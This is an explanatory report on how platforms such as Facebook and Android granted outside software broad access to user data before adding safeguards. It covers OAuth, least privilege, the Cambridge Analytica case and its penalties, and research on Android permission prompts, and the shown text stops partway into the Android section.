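# Platforms that opened powerful APIs before safeguards, and what followed

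## How platforms give outside software access, and what taking it back means

A computing platform is a product that other companies' software runs on or draws data from. Phone operating systems, web browsers, office suites, social networks and mail services are all platforms. The company behind a platform decides what outside programs may read and do there. Facebook, Google, Microsoft and the makers of web browsers each gave outside developers wide access to people's data or machines at first, then tightened the rules after some of that access caused harm.

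"Taking access back" can mean several actions, and a platform can take one without the others. Tracing a single request from start to finish makes the differences easier to see.

### A calendar app and a mailbox

Suppose a small company makes a calendar app that can find flight bookings and meeting invitations in a person's email and add them to the calendar. To do this, the app has to read the mailbox, which a different company runs. The mail company is the platform. It offers an application programming interface (API), a defined set of requests that one program can use to read data from another or make it act. One request might return a list of messages, another might return the text of a single message, and a third might send a new one.

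The calendar app needs a permission as well as an API, because an API alone gives it no right to use anything. A permission is a right granted to a piece of software to use one kind of data or function. Reading mail and sending mail are different permissions, though a platform may well bundle them.

Apps traditionally got such access by asking the user for the mailbox password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems with this. The app had to store the password, typically in readable form, and could reach everything in the account with no time limit. The user could not shut out one app without changing the password, which shut out all the others too. A break-in at any one of the apps exposed the whole account.

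OAuth is a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules. It replaces the user's password with an access token, a string of characters that a program presents to an API to prove that it may act for the user. Each token has a scope, the named range of data and actions it covers.

The mail company decides which scopes exist. OAuth itself defines none, according to *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a draft of the next version. An app can only request a scope that somebody has defined. Google's scopes for Gmail range from viewing messages while an add-on is open to reading, sending and permanently deleting all of a person's mail, but none covers only messages about appointments. A calendar app that searches for bookings in the background will therefore get more access than it needs.

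### The OAuth grant, step by step

The developer first registers the app with the mail company and receives an identifier. If the app runs on a server, the developer also receives a secret that the app can later use to prove its identity.

The grant begins when the user clicks something like "connect my mail". The app sends the user's browser to a page on the mail company's authorization server, which issues tokens. The app also sends its identifier, the scope it requests and an address where the browser should return.

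On that page, the mail company signs the user in and shows a consent screen. This is a kind of approval prompt, a message that asks a person to allow or refuse access or an action. The user types the password only on this page, so the calendar company never sees it. If the user agrees, the server sends the browser back to the app with a temporary code. The app may use the code only once, and Hardt recommends that it expire within ten minutes.

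The calendar company's server then sends this code and the app's secret directly to the authorization server, which returns an access token. This exchange is meant to keep the token out of the browser, where other software might read it, and to let the mail company check which app is collecting it. The authorization server may grant the token a narrower scope than the app requested.

To read messages, the app attaches the token to each API call. The mail server checks that the token has not expired and that its scope covers the call, then returns the messages. Most such tokens are "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who has them, including a thief.

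That is one reason to give access tokens short lives; the example token in the 2012 standard lasts one hour. So that users don't have to approve a calendar app every hour, the authorization server can also issue a refresh token, which the app exchanges for new access tokens without the user present. Hardt describes refresh tokens as "typically long-lasting". In an example from Hardt and colleagues, a server keeps extending a refresh token as long as the app uses it at least once every seven days. Under that rule, a calendar app that checks for new mail each night could keep its access indefinitely, even if the user last opened it years ago. The one-hour limit therefore contains the damage from a stolen access token but does very little to limit how long the user's grant lasts.

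The last step is revocation. The user can end the grant from the account's settings page, the mail company can end it at any time, and the app can ask for its own tokens to be cancelled. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) standardised the app's request, partly so that a grant would not stay active without the user's knowledge after the user removed the app.

Outside software can keep its access for a short time even after a proper revocation. Some access tokens are only references that the mail server checks with the authorization server at every call, and these can stop working immediately. Others contain the authorization themselves, and the mail server accepts them without that check. These may keep working until they expire, even though the refresh token has already been revoked.

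Software on a person's own computer or phone often gets access without a token. Instead, the operating system or browser records what each program may do and checks requests against that record, though for some kinds of software it checks almost nothing once the program is running. As with OAuth, someone still has to end the access that was granted. The platform company does this by shipping an update with new rules, which has no effect on machines that never install it.

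### Where a safeguard can sit

The usual standard for judging this access is the rule of least privilege, which the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. It holds that every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The rule limits the damage from an accident or an error. It also makes misuse easier to trace, because fewer programs had the privilege that was misused.

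They paired it with a second rule, that the default should be no access, and argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. When a system grants access case by case, a mistake tends to refuse somebody who should get in, and that person complains. If the system instead allows everything except known bad cases, a mistake tends to let in somebody who should be kept out, and nobody may notice in normal use. A platform that opens widely and restricts later is a system of the second kind.

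The mail company can first apply least privilege during review, before the app gets any access. Google, for instance, sorts Gmail scopes into three levels of sensitivity and examines apps more closely as the level rises. A developer who stores data from the top level on servers must also go through a security assessment. Google's reviewers ask for a reason for each scope, and the sample answer in its *Requesting Minimum Scopes* is from a scheduling app that displays the user's calendar. But reviewers examine an app as its developer describes it at the time, and a later version or owner may behave differently.

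Narrow scopes do not depend on anyone's honesty, because the server refuses requests outside them. In *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security*, the standards body's 2025 guidance, Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues recommend restricting each token to the minimum access needed, down to particular servers and actions. Timing also helps. Google advises developers not to request calendar access until the user presses the "Add to Calendar" button. But these are recommendations, and a platform that offers only one broad scope can still fully comply with the OAuth protocol.

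Consent leaves the judgement to the user, who sees the app's name and a list of data but cannot see what the calendar company will do with the mail afterwards.

Logging records each access but prevents nothing by itself. Saltzer and Schroeder thought that a tamperproof record of when somebody last used each file might help its owner discover misuse, but they noted that designers rarely relied on this because a clever attacker could undo the record. A mail company has an advantage over a 1975 computer centre because every API call passes through the company's own servers, so the app can't tamper with the log. The log can show that the calendar app read four thousand messages in a night, but not where the messages went next.

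Expiry means a grant lapses unless somebody renews it. In some cases, Google lets users share data for only 30 or 180 days. Expiry is probably the most underrated safeguard, since it works even when the user, the developer and the platform have all forgotten the grant exists.

The only remaining control is enforcement after the fact. The platform writes rules about what developers may do with the data, and cuts off or sues those who break them. But it can act only once it discovers a violation, and by then the harm may be complete.

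### Why platforms open early

A new platform needs outside developers to attract users, because they can build far more features than the company could alone, and it needs users to attract developers. Each new app makes the platform a little more attractive to both groups, so the company has good reason to make the first apps easy to write. App review, narrow permissions and repeated consent requests slow developers down when the company most wants to win them over.

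The OAuth standard made a similar but smaller trade of security for ease of development. In 2012 Hardt recommended encryption for the address at which an app receives its code but did not require it, saying that a requirement would be "a significant hurdle for many client developers". The 2026 draft requires encryption for all such addresses except those on the user's own machine.

Nobody knows in advance what developers will build, which is a reasonable argument for giving them broad access for a trial period, but not for letting the early grants last forever. A company that sets narrow scopes before the first app exists is guessing, and may forbid the very uses that would have made the platform worthwhile.

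Once apps depend on the access, restricting it harms people such as the calendar company's staff and the customers who have built years of habits around its app. Saltzer and Schroeder described a smaller version of this dilemma, in which an owner revokes access to a file while somebody is using it. Letting that person finish may be unacceptable if the file is sensitive, but cutting them off at once "may severely disrupt the user". Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues concede that their stricter rules may stop existing systems from working together, but still urge everyone to upgrade.

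Developers notice the same day when a platform closes an API, and they complain loudly, but people whose data leaks through an open API may never learn of it. A company that responds to the complaints it hears will therefore tend to restrict access too late. It may also not know what access each app needs if it never asked developers to explain.

Advance notice gives developers time to adapt to new restrictions, but it also leaves users exposed for longer. Andy Wen, a product manager at Google, announced new Gmail rules in October 2018 that took effect the following January. Wen (2018) explained in *Elevating user trust in our API ecosystem* that developers might need time to adjust their apps.

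### Five questions for judging a withdrawal

A platform withdraws access when it removes or narrows access it had granted to outside software. Announcements of withdrawals tend to sound alike, but the results can be very different. Five questions reveal the differences, and they apply to Facebook's friends data as well as to a browser extension or an Office macro.

1. Did new grants stop? From some date the platform refuses the access to apps or users that did not already have it. This is the easiest part, because no working software breaks.

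2. Did existing grants end? The calendar app's refresh token does not stop working merely because the mail company has changed its rules for newcomers. The company has to invalidate it, and the app's users will notice. The two dates can differ even within one plan: for apps that missed the Gmail review, Wen set 22 February 2019 as the last day for new grants and 31 March as the last day for existing ones.

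3. Who was excepted? Platforms often keep an exception list, the developers who keep an access after its withdrawal from everyone else (Facebook's documents say "whitelist"). The length of the list reveals little, since one large partner may hold more data than a thousand small apps. It is more useful to know who was on it, for how long, and whether users could have known.

4. Was data already taken recovered, or harm undone? Revoking a token stops further reading and leaves every copied message where it is. Google tells users who cut off an app that they may need to contact its maker and request deletion. Saltzer and Schroeder had a phrase for control that continues after release, "putting strings on information", and found such systems rare and incomplete in 1975. OAuth adds no strings either: a revocation request names a token and contains no instruction about data. Where the access was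 to a machine, the equivalent question is whether anyone repaired the damage.

5. How many years passed from opening to restriction? The count runs from the year in which outside developers in general could first use the access to the year in which the restriction took effect for software already in use. An announcement does not stop the clock, and exceptions that ran longer need a date of their own. A long interval does not prove neglect, since the harm may have appeared late. It does give a rough idea of how many grants and copies had piled up by the time anyone tried to deal with them.

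## Facebook's friends data: opened in 2010, closed in 2015, with exceptions until 2018

Facebook once let outside apps read the data of a user's friends, even if those friends had never installed the app. The equivalent in the calendar example would be one customer clicking "connect my mail" and also giving the app access to the mailboxes of everyone in their address book. Facebook ended this access for most developers in 2015. There is a good deal of evidence about what the company knew and when, because US regulators and a British parliamentary committee later obtained its internal documents.

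The fullest account is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), in which the government accused Facebook of breaking an earlier order of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Facebook settled, so the allegations were never tested at trial. Many of them quote or summarise Facebook's own documents, which makes them stronger than bare accusations, though the government chose which documents to use.

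### One person's consent, hundreds of people's data

Facebook launched the first version of its Graph API in April 2010. The API let outside software query the "graph", the company's record of people, their posts and the connections between them. Before someone installed an app, Facebook showed a consent screen listing the kinds of data the app requested. Once the person agreed, the app could read their data and also request data about their friends. Facebook released the friends' data with only the installer's consent, even if the friends didn't use the app or know it existed.

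The U.S. Department of Justice lists thirty kinds of friends' data that an app could collect this way. They include birthdays, photos, home towns and likes, but also work history, relationship details, religious and political views, check-ins (posts that record where someone is) and whether the friend was online. By default, Facebook withheld only two categories, "Religious and political views" and "Interested in". Developers could get the rest by asking, unless the friend had changed a setting.

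Many users believed they had restricted their data. A user could limit a post or a profile field to "Friends", and Facebook's pages presented this as a choice about which people could see it. But any app that one of those friends used could also access it.

Facebook did little to vet developers. According to the government, a developer ticked a box to accept the platform's policies, and an automated tool confirmed that the app had a working link to a privacy policy. Facebook did not review the policy itself. Its rules limited apps to requesting data they needed to run or to improve the user's experience, which is close to the rule of least privilege, but Facebook routinely granted broad permissions without checking requests against that limit. The platform had more than 36 million apps in 2012, too many to review by hand. A workable safeguard would have had to be built into the API, for instance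 as a friends permission that stayed off until a developer applied for it.

### An opt-out on a different page

Users who wanted to keep their data from friends' apps first had to find out that those apps could get it. For most of the period, nothing on the main Privacy Settings page indicated this. The control, called "Apps others use", was at the bottom of a separate page under the "Apps" tab, apart from the settings for apps the user had installed. Beside it, Facebook explained that people who could see your information "can bring it with them when they use apps". The user then had to click "edit" and switch off the data categories.

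On the same page, users could instead turn off Facebook's whole app platform, but this also stopped them from using any apps. The warning beside this switch described what friends could no longer share "with you", but not what Facebook was sharing about you. Very few people used either control. People who avoided apps had the least reason to open a page called "Apps", so the most cautious users were probably among the least likely to find the opt-out.

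The FTC had already accused Facebook of deceiving users about this arrangement, and Facebook settled by accepting an order that became final in August 2012. The order prohibited Facebook from misrepresenting how much control people had over their information or how much access third parties had to it. It also required a privacy programme and an outside assessment every two years.

Around that time Facebook added a line to the top of the Privacy Settings page, reminding users that the people they shared with "can always share your information with others, including apps". About four months after the order took effect, Facebook removed the line from the desktop page. It removed the mobile version around March 2013, along with a link to the app settings. The opt-out stayed where it was. The parts of the order that the government later relied on covered how Facebook described the sharing and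 managed its risks. They did not require Facebook to close the API, and apps kept receiving friends' data for almost three years after the order became final.

### Kogan's app: 270,000 installations and up to 87 million people

The best-known misuse of this access began with a personality quiz. Aleksandr Kogan, an academic researcher in the United Kingdom, created a Facebook app in November 2013 and at first used it only for his own studies. *SEC v. Facebook, Inc* (2019), a parallel Securities and Exchange Commission complaint about what Facebook told its investors, describes what happened next without naming him.

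Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that wanted to target advertising to voters based on their personalities, approached Kogan in January 2014. They signed an agreement that June. Over the summer and early autumn, a survey company hired by Kogan's business recruited and paid about 270,000 Facebook users to install the app and take a standard personality test. The app collected the names, birth dates, gender and locations of these users and many of their friends, along with the pages they had "liked".

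The friends had not taken the personality test, so Kogan predicted their scores from their likes. To do this, he used the test answers and likes of the 270,000 paid volunteers to work out which likes tended to go with which traits. He matched the scores to Cambridge Analytica's voter records in eleven states and sent them to the firm. Under a second agreement, in January 2015, the firm paid Kogan's business £200,000 and received names, birthdays, locations, scores and some page likes for about 30 million US users, most of them friends of the volunteers.

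Facebook's own estimate of the number affected is higher. In April 2018, Mike Schroepfer, then the company's chief technology officer, wrote in *An Update on Our Plans to Restrict Data Access on Facebook* that the information of "up to 87 million people", most of them in the United States, "may have been improperly shared". With 270,000 installations, that is about 322 people for each one, including the installer. Only about 0.3 percent of the 87 million had installed the app. Since many installers must have had friends in common, the average installer would have needed somewhat more than 321 friends to produce that total.

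Facebook gave 87 million as an upper limit on the number of people whose data the app may have exposed, but news reports often give it as the number of profiles that Cambridge Analytica received. The 30 million in the SEC complaint is the number of US users whose data Kogan handed over. That figure is better for judging Cambridge Analytica's conduct, while the 87 million is a better guide to what the API permitted.

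Only 272 Canadians installed the app, but Facebook estimates that it may have disclosed the data of more than 600,000, or about 2,200 per installation, according to CIPPIC (2026), a Canadian internet-law clinic that took part in the court case. Most of these Canadians were probably friends of installers in other countries, since 272 people are unlikely to have had that many friends between them.

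Kogan broke Facebook's rules by selling the data, but not by reading the friends' profiles, which the API was built to allow. He also supplied data on about 30 million US users to a second company, which the SEC calls only "Company A".

### What Facebook knew in 2013

By August 2013, before Kogan's app existed, Facebook had decided to end developers' access to friends' data. The reason, according to an internal document that the U.S. Department of Justice quotes, was that users "should not be able to act as a proxy" for reaching the personal information of friends who had shown no interest in an app.

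The next month Facebook audited a set of apps to decide whether to revoke their permissions. Over 30 days these apps had made hundreds of millions of requests, many of them for friends' photos, work histories, relationships and locations. One app made more than 450 million requests, roughly 33 times its number of monthly users, or about one request per user per day. A busy app could generate that many without any abuse. The kinds of data the apps requested are better evidence of a problem, as is the reaction of a Facebook employee who saw the volume and wrote that "we are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason".

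In October 2013 senior managers observed that developers were making more than 800 billion API calls of all kinds a month, and that they were widely misusing the friends permissions. In 2014 the managers considered reports that more than 13,000 apps requested friends' data every day. That is a very small share of the 36 million registered apps, even though many of those were surely idle. If the 13,000 figure is roughly right, Facebook could have written to the developer of each app that requested friends' data and asked what the data was for.

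The government alleged that Facebook planned to ask some developers whether they needed the data, and that it chose them by their advertising budgets. In 2013 the company considered a threshold of $250,000 in mobile advertising spending. Facebook would ask apps above the threshold to confirm that they needed the data, and apps below it would lose access. An app's advertising budget does not show whether it needs data about its users' friends. The complaint does not specify how widely Facebook applied this test, but it alleges that the company weighed advertising, revenue and offers of data in return when it prepared the second version of the API. It also alleges that how severely and quickly Facebook punished developers who broke its rules depended on their value to the company.

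Some of the same story also emerged through a lawsuit by Six4Three, whose app Pikinis searched for photos of a user's friends in swimwear. Six4Three sued Facebook after losing the friends' data the app depended on, and the lawsuit gave it access to confidential Facebook documents. In 2018 a British parliamentary committee obtained them from Six4Three's chief executive, who was threatened with arrest during a business trip to London, as Kirka (2018) reported in *UK accuses Facebook of giving certain companies preferential access to users’ data*. The committee published 250 pages. Its chair, Damian Collins, called the linking of friends' data to a developer's financial value "a recurring feature of the documents".

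Facebook replied that it had often discussed internally how to build a sustainable business, as any company would, and that it had "never sold people's data". It also objected that Six4Three had picked the documents to suit its lawsuit. That is a reason for caution, especially since Six4Three was suing to regain access to friends' data, not to protect it. But the Justice Department's account of 2013 also draws on company documents and supports the same conclusion. The committee's papers also led to a claim that Facebook used API limits against competitors.

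### Two years from the decision to the shutdown

Facebook announced the change on 30 April 2014 at F8, its developer conference. The keynote speaker promised that from then on "everyone has to choose to share their own data with an app themselves". New apps had to use a second version of the Graph API, which did not offer friends' data. Existing apps could keep collecting it for another year. The government alleged that Facebook did not tell users about the extra year.

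Kogan created his app about three months after Facebook's internal decision and recruited his 270,000 volunteers in the months after the public announcement. By that summer, new apps could not collect friends' data, but Kogan's app already existed and could do so until April 2015. If Facebook had ended existing apps' access to friends' data on the day of the announcement, Kogan would have had the volunteers' own data and whatever his app had gathered earlier, but not the data of most of the tens of millions of friends whose data it later collected.

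There was a real case for some delay, because apps built around friends' data would otherwise have broken overnight, and Facebook wanted to review each app's remaining permissions before moving it to the new system. But it is doubtful that every app needed a full year. Facebook could have frozen the friends permissions of any app that suddenly began paying people to install it, or set a shorter deadline for apps that gave no reason for needing the data.

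At the deadline, Facebook shut off access thoroughly for ordinary developers. Cross (2015), in *What to Expect on April 30*, told them that Facebook would begin upgrading every remaining app automatically. Permissions such as the one for friends' photos would disappear, and apps could use only permissions that Facebook's reviewers had approved. This applied to existing users as well as new ones, so earlier grants ended too, without users having to install an update.

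By then, Facebook's reviewers had examined more than 40,000 apps. Apps on the new login system requested half as many permissions on average as those on the old one, and the share of people who completed a login was 11 percentage points higher. Facebook published these figures to persuade developers to move, and the apps that moved early may not have been typical. Still, the figures suggest that developers had been requesting a lot of data they didn't need. Users' refusals probably explain little of the reduction, since people approved the commonly requested permissions more than 97 percent of the time.

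Developers in general had access to friends' data for at least five years, from the launch of the API in 2010 to the end of existing grants in 2015. The sharing may have begun earlier, because the government dates it to "at least as early as 2010". Some developers kept access for three more years.

### More than two dozen developers kept access

After 30 April 2015, Facebook privately let more than two dozen developers keep using the old API. The U.S. Department of Justice describes them as gaming, retail and technology companies, along with makers of dating apps and other social services. Some kept access for months and others for years. A few had received it through a beta test and kept it until June 2018. Facebook did not tell users about the exceptions, so someone who limited a post to friends could not have known that these companies might receive it.

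The British committee named Airbnb and Netflix among the companies with such agreements and said they had kept "full access to friends data". The Jordan Times reported that the documents also named the dating app Badoo and the ride-hailing company Lyft. Lyft wanted to show passengers sharing a car which friends they had in common, as an "ice breaker", even if those friends did not use Lyft. Facebook approved the request because it thought this would help passengers feel safe.

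In its *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018), Facebook called the extensions "short term" and said that they served only to keep specific functions working while developers updated their apps. The company also distinguished friends' data from lists of friends. A spokesperson quoted in Jeffrey's *Facebook denies UK allegations after Six4Three document dump* said that Facebook had in some cases let developers see a list of a user's friends with names and profile pictures, which it did not regard as the friends' private information. The company's response, in a copy on Zeus News, adds that exception lists are common practice when a company tests new features.

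The distinction is a good answer for some of these companies, but not all. Lyft's request seems to have been about showing people their mutual friends, which is much less than the old API had offered. But according to the government's complaint, filed seven months later, permissions on the exception list included friends' likes, locations, education, relationship status, photos and religion. "Short term" is also hard to reconcile with access that ended in June 2018, more than three years after the general shutdown. Nobody seems to have remembered to end the beta testers' access, which a fixed expiry date would have done automatically.

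### Written promises and missing records

Closing the API did not affect data that had already left Facebook, and the company could do little to get that data deleted, as its attempt with Cambridge Analytica shows. On 11 December 2015 *The Guardian* reported that Kogan had supplied Cambridge Analytica with profiles of Facebook users. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, a Facebook employee contacted Kogan and the firm the same day, and within days both admitted that Kogan had transferred personality scores. Facebook told them to delete the data, and the firm replied that it had.

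Six months later Kogan signed a certificate saying that he had deleted everything his app collected. He also reported in it that he had given the firm people's names, birthdays, locations and likes as well as scores, which contradicted what he and the firm had said in December. Facebook obtained a similar certificate from Cambridge Analytica in April 2017. To conclude that the data was gone, Facebook was therefore relying on written statements from two parties whose earlier statements had turned out to be wrong. More than 30 Facebook employees knew about the transfer, but the company first told the public on 16 March 2018 that it had known since 2015.

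Facebook then began investigating every app that had had access to large amounts of information before the 2014 changes. *An Update on Our App Developer Investigation*, written for the company by Archibong, reported that Facebook had looked at millions of apps and suspended tens of thousands, from about 400 developers. Archibong cautioned against reading too much into the number, since many of the suspended apps were still in testing and others were suspended because their developers had not answered Facebook's questions. Facebook banned only a few apps outright, including myPersonality, which had shared data with researchers and companies and then refused an audit. Separately, in July 2018, Facebook cut off API access for hundreds of thousands of inactive apps whose developers had not submitted them for a new review (Archibong, 2018, *An Update on Facebook App Review*).

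Archibong also wrote that the investigation had confirmed no misuse beyond the cases Facebook had already made public. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the Justice Department alleged that Facebook had no organised system for tracking the data it released, and so could not establish where most of it had gone or how developers had used it. Without those records, an investigator can still find developers who behave suspiciously or refuse to cooperate, but it is much harder to catch one who secretly sold a copy of the data in 2012 and cooperates with the investigation.

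### Why the 90-day expiry rule failed

In the April 2018 announcement that gave the figure of 87 million, Schroepfer also set out new limits on apps. Facebook would no longer let them request religious or political views, relationship details, education or work history, or several kinds of activity data. It would also stop an app from requesting data about anyone who seemed not to have used it for three months, though the app could keep the data it already had. Facebook applied the three-month rule to all its users within about two months.

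It had a flaw from the first day, which the Federal Trade Commission's *Preliminary Finding of Facts in Support of the Order to Show Cause* explains in detail. The findings are preliminary, but the technical account rests largely on Facebook's own submissions and testimony. Suppose two friends, Ana and Ben, both sign in to a game with their Facebook accounts.

1. Ben allows the game to read his birthday, plays for a while and then stops.

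2. After 90 days Facebook treats the game as expired for Ben. If the game presents Ben's access token and requests his birthday, the expiry check finds that Ben is inactive and refuses. This part worked.

3. Ana still plays. The game wants to suggest friends of her own age for her to play with, so it presents Ana's token and requests Ben's birthday.

4. The expiry check looks up the person whose token the game has presented. That is Ana, who is active, so the request passes. No check looks at whether Ben is still active.

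5. Ben once authorised the game to read his birthday, and he lets Ana see it on Facebook. Nothing else therefore blocks the request, and Facebook returns the birthday.

The code needed to check both the person whose token the app used and the person whose data Facebook was about to return, but it checked only the first. Saltzer and Schroeder had called in 1975 for a check on every access to every object, but Facebook's engineers had put one on only some of the ways to reach the data.

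This leak was narrower than the original access to friends' data. Ben had installed the game and once agreed to the access, whereas Kogan's app reached people who had never agreed to it. But in both cases an app used one person's token to obtain another person's data, without checking whether the second person currently agreed. A Facebook representative testified that the oversight was not something the engineers "would have known to test for", but after Cambridge Analytica, a request for a friend's data was surely among the first things to test.

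Haste probably contributed to the fault. A Facebook engineer wrote in April 2018 that the team had made two years' worth of changes to the product in about three weeks. Another engineer noticed the fault in June 2020, more than two years after launch, and Facebook told the FTC on 29 June and the public on 1 July. Users had little chance of noticing it, because Facebook said on its settings page that expired apps could not receive further private information, and Privacy Checkup, its tool for reviewing settings, did not show expired apps.

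The fault exposed non-public information about 17.4 million users. For most of them, apps requested only data that rarely changes, such as a birthday or home town, which an app may well have already held from when the person used it. For about 1.6 million people, apps requested newer kinds of data, including private photos, which they received for 95,587 people, and private feeds, which they received for 81,865. Some 1,300 apps obtained data this way between June 2019 and July 2020, a count that leaves out the rule's first fourteen months.

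### Penalties, and the cases still open

Facebook's 2019 settlement with the FTC included a $5 billion penalty, a record at the time. That was about a month of the company's revenue, based on the government's figures for 2018. On the same day, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle the SEC's case alleging that it had misled investors.

The settlement also brought a new order, the 2020 Order, which placed more controls on the API than the 2012 order had. Developers must certify each year that they follow Facebook's terms and state a purpose for every type of data they use. If they fail to do so and don't correct it within 30 days at most, Facebook must cut off their access to the data concerned. Facebook must also test developers' compliance at least once a year. When it finds a violation, it may consider only the violation's severity and effect, the developer's malice or history, and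 the law, so it cannot be lenient with a developer for being a large advertiser.

US states pursued their own claims for years afterwards. In August 2026 Meta, as Facebook renamed itself in 2021, agreed to pay $459.3 million to 46 states and two territories over Cambridge Analytica. Kint (2026), in *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement*, found that the payment was part of a settlement of about $17 billion that otherwise concerned harm to children. In return, the states gave up related claims against the company, including future claims based on facts not yet known. This concession is valuable to Meta because it never traced much of the data it had released.

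New Mexico refused to join and went to trial. On 25 September 2026, a jury found more than 43 million violations of the state's consumer protection law. The number is so large because, on some counts, the jury found one violation for each of the state's 2.1 million residents, whether or not they used Facebook. The jury also found that the company had misled the public about its investigation of app developers (Schuettler, 2026, *New Mexico jury finds Facebook liable for deceiving users about privacy protections*). Meta disputes the verdict. Its lawyers argued that the state had found only one other data breach in five years of gathering evidence.

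On 21 October the judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion. He wrote that the company's statements were part of "a coherent strategy designed to mislead the public", as Picchi (2026) reported in *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion to New Mexico for misleading consumers*. The award is more than fifty times what the 46 states and two territories accepted together, although it also covers statements about content moderation. It may be reduced or overturned, because Meta has said it will appeal. Meta argued for a ceiling of $3.4 billion because it said the state had not shown that anyone in New Mexico saw the statements or was harmed by them, according to ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users* (2026).

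The British penalty was much smaller. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, fined Facebook £500,000 in 2018, the maximum under the law then in force. Facebook appealed, but agreed in 2019 to pay without admitting liability.

In Canada the central legal question is still open. The country's privacy commissioner found that Facebook had failed to obtain meaningful consent and to safeguard people's information. A court dismissed the commissioner's case, but an appeal court reversed that decision in September 2024. Facebook has argued that nobody has proved the app or Cambridge Analytica collected any Canadian's data, according to National Magazine's *a strong signal to social media giants*. The Supreme Court of Canada heard the company's appeal on 19 March 2026 and reserved judgment, and the Canadian Privacy Law Blog (2026) still described the case as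 undecided on 26 October.

The judges must decide what counts as meaningful consent and how far an organisation must monitor the third parties to which it discloses personal information, according to Bennett Jones' *Privacy Goes to the Top Court*. Under the first Graph API, Facebook obtained promises from developers and acted on violations that came to its attention. The court's ruling on monitoring will determine whether that is enough under Canadian law.

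## Android permissions: from one question at installation to limits set by Google

Facebook let anyone who installed an app consent on behalf of all their friends. Android, Google's phone operating system, asked the phone's owner for consent and listed everything the app could use. But until 2015 it asked only once, before installation, and the owner had to accept the whole list or go without the app.

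### Accept the whole list or cancel

An Android developer lists the permissions an app needs in a file packaged with the app, and the operating system denies it any others. This made Android much stricter from the start than traditional computers, where a program inherits every right of the person who runs it.

The problem was that users had to accept all of an app's permissions or cancel the installation. After they pressed "Download" in Google's app store, a second page listed the permissions under large category headings, with a smaller label for each permission and more detail if the user tapped on it. A user could not install a game but deny it access to the address book, and Android did not ask again when the game first opened the address book.

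Android 2.2 had 134 permissions, according to *Android Permissions*, a 2012 University of California, Berkeley study by Felt, Ha and colleagues. Google did not review or restrict apps, so protecting people from apps that requested too much access depended almost entirely on the permission list.

### Few people read the list

The Berkeley researchers tested the permissions list in two ways in the autumn of 2011. They surveyed 308 Android users, whom they recruited through advertisements inside apps and rewarded with a free song. They also met 25 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, who did not know the study was about security, and watched them install a coupon app on their own phones. After each participant had passed the permissions page, the researchers asked what had been on it.

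In the survey, 17.5 percent said they had looked at the permissions the last time they installed an app. In the laboratory study, 4 of the 24 people whose results counted (17 percent) looked at them. Another ten knew that the page listed permissions but did not look, and the remaining ten (42 percent) did not know the list existed. "I don't ever pay attention," one of these ten said. "I just accept and download it." A group of 24 is too small for a precise estimate, and the true share of people who look could be anywhere from 5 to 37 percent. But the survey relied on what people said about themselves and the laboratory study on what they did, so the close match is some evidence that the estimate is about right.

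Reading the list didn't help much if people misunderstood it. Each survey respondent answered three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of the 302 who completed them, or 3 percent, got all three right. That figure is easy to overinterpret, because an answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong one. About half of all answers included at least one correct choice, so many people had a rough idea.

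Some of the mistakes were still serious. Android listed the permission to place phone calls under the heading "Services that cost you money". Thirty respondents knew that it let an app place calls, and 27 thought it let an app charge purchases to their credit card. Even the researchers made a mistake when they wrote a question about the camera permission, and later found out that any app could view and edit the photo library without permission.

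Repetition probably made people less careful. About 90 percent of apps showed a list of permissions, and three of the ten laboratory participants who knew about the lists but ignored them said they used to look at them. One woman had stopped worrying about the location permission because so many of her apps requested it.

The lists did some good, since a fifth of the laboratory participants could describe a time when permissions had made them cancel an installation. Felt and colleagues hoped that this minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews, which 22 of the 25 participants read before choosing an app. That could work for a popular app, but only after its first users had installed it.

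### Four ways to ask

A second paper from the same group that year proposed a different approach. Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask for Permission*, argued that platforms were wrong to ask for every permission in the same way. Android put 124 permissions into its installation lists, while iOS, Apple's system for phones, interrupted the user about only two. The researchers treated human attention as a limited supply that every warning uses up. They proposed that a platform choose a method for each permission separately, by working through these questions in order:

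1. Can the user easily undo the action, or would abuse be merely annoying? If so, the platform should grant the permission automatically and keep a record of which app used it. Changing the wallpaper is an example.

2. Does the user start the action, or can the user adjust it? If so, the platform should use "trusted UI", a part of the screen that appears inside the app but that only the platform controls. When an app needs a photo, for instance, the platform opens its own photo chooser, and the app gets only the photos the user picks.

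3. Can the action wait for an answer? If so, the platform should interrupt with a prompt while the app is running.

4. Does the app have to act when nobody is there to answer? Only then should the platform ask at installation. A security app that deletes the text messages on a stolen phone needs its permission in advance, because the thief has the phone.

The researchers applied this procedure to 83 smartphone permissions. They would grant 55 percent automatically and handle 23 percent through trusted UI, leaving 16 percent for prompts and 6 percent for approval at installation. After reviewing the twenty most popular free iPhone apps, they calculated that a user would see an average of one prompt for every four apps. They did not test the scheme on users.

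Trusted UI is the most attractive of the four methods because the user grants access by doing the task itself, such as choosing a photo, and never faces a separate security question. It is also the hardest to design, since the platform's controls have to suit every app. For example, a shutter button doesn't suit a cycling app that takes photos automatically along a route, because the rider would never press it.

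Developers also have to use the trusted screens a platform provides. Android already had one for sending text messages, but it also offered a permission to send them directly, and developers often chose the permission. Felt and colleagues therefore advised platforms not to offer two routes to the same data, or at least to make the broader one less appealing, but Google took years to act on this advice.

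### Most access happened out of sight

Both papers dealt with how apps got permissions. *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015) measured how apps used them afterwards. The researchers modified Android to record every request for a permission-protected resource, and 36 people used phones with this version as their main phones for a week.

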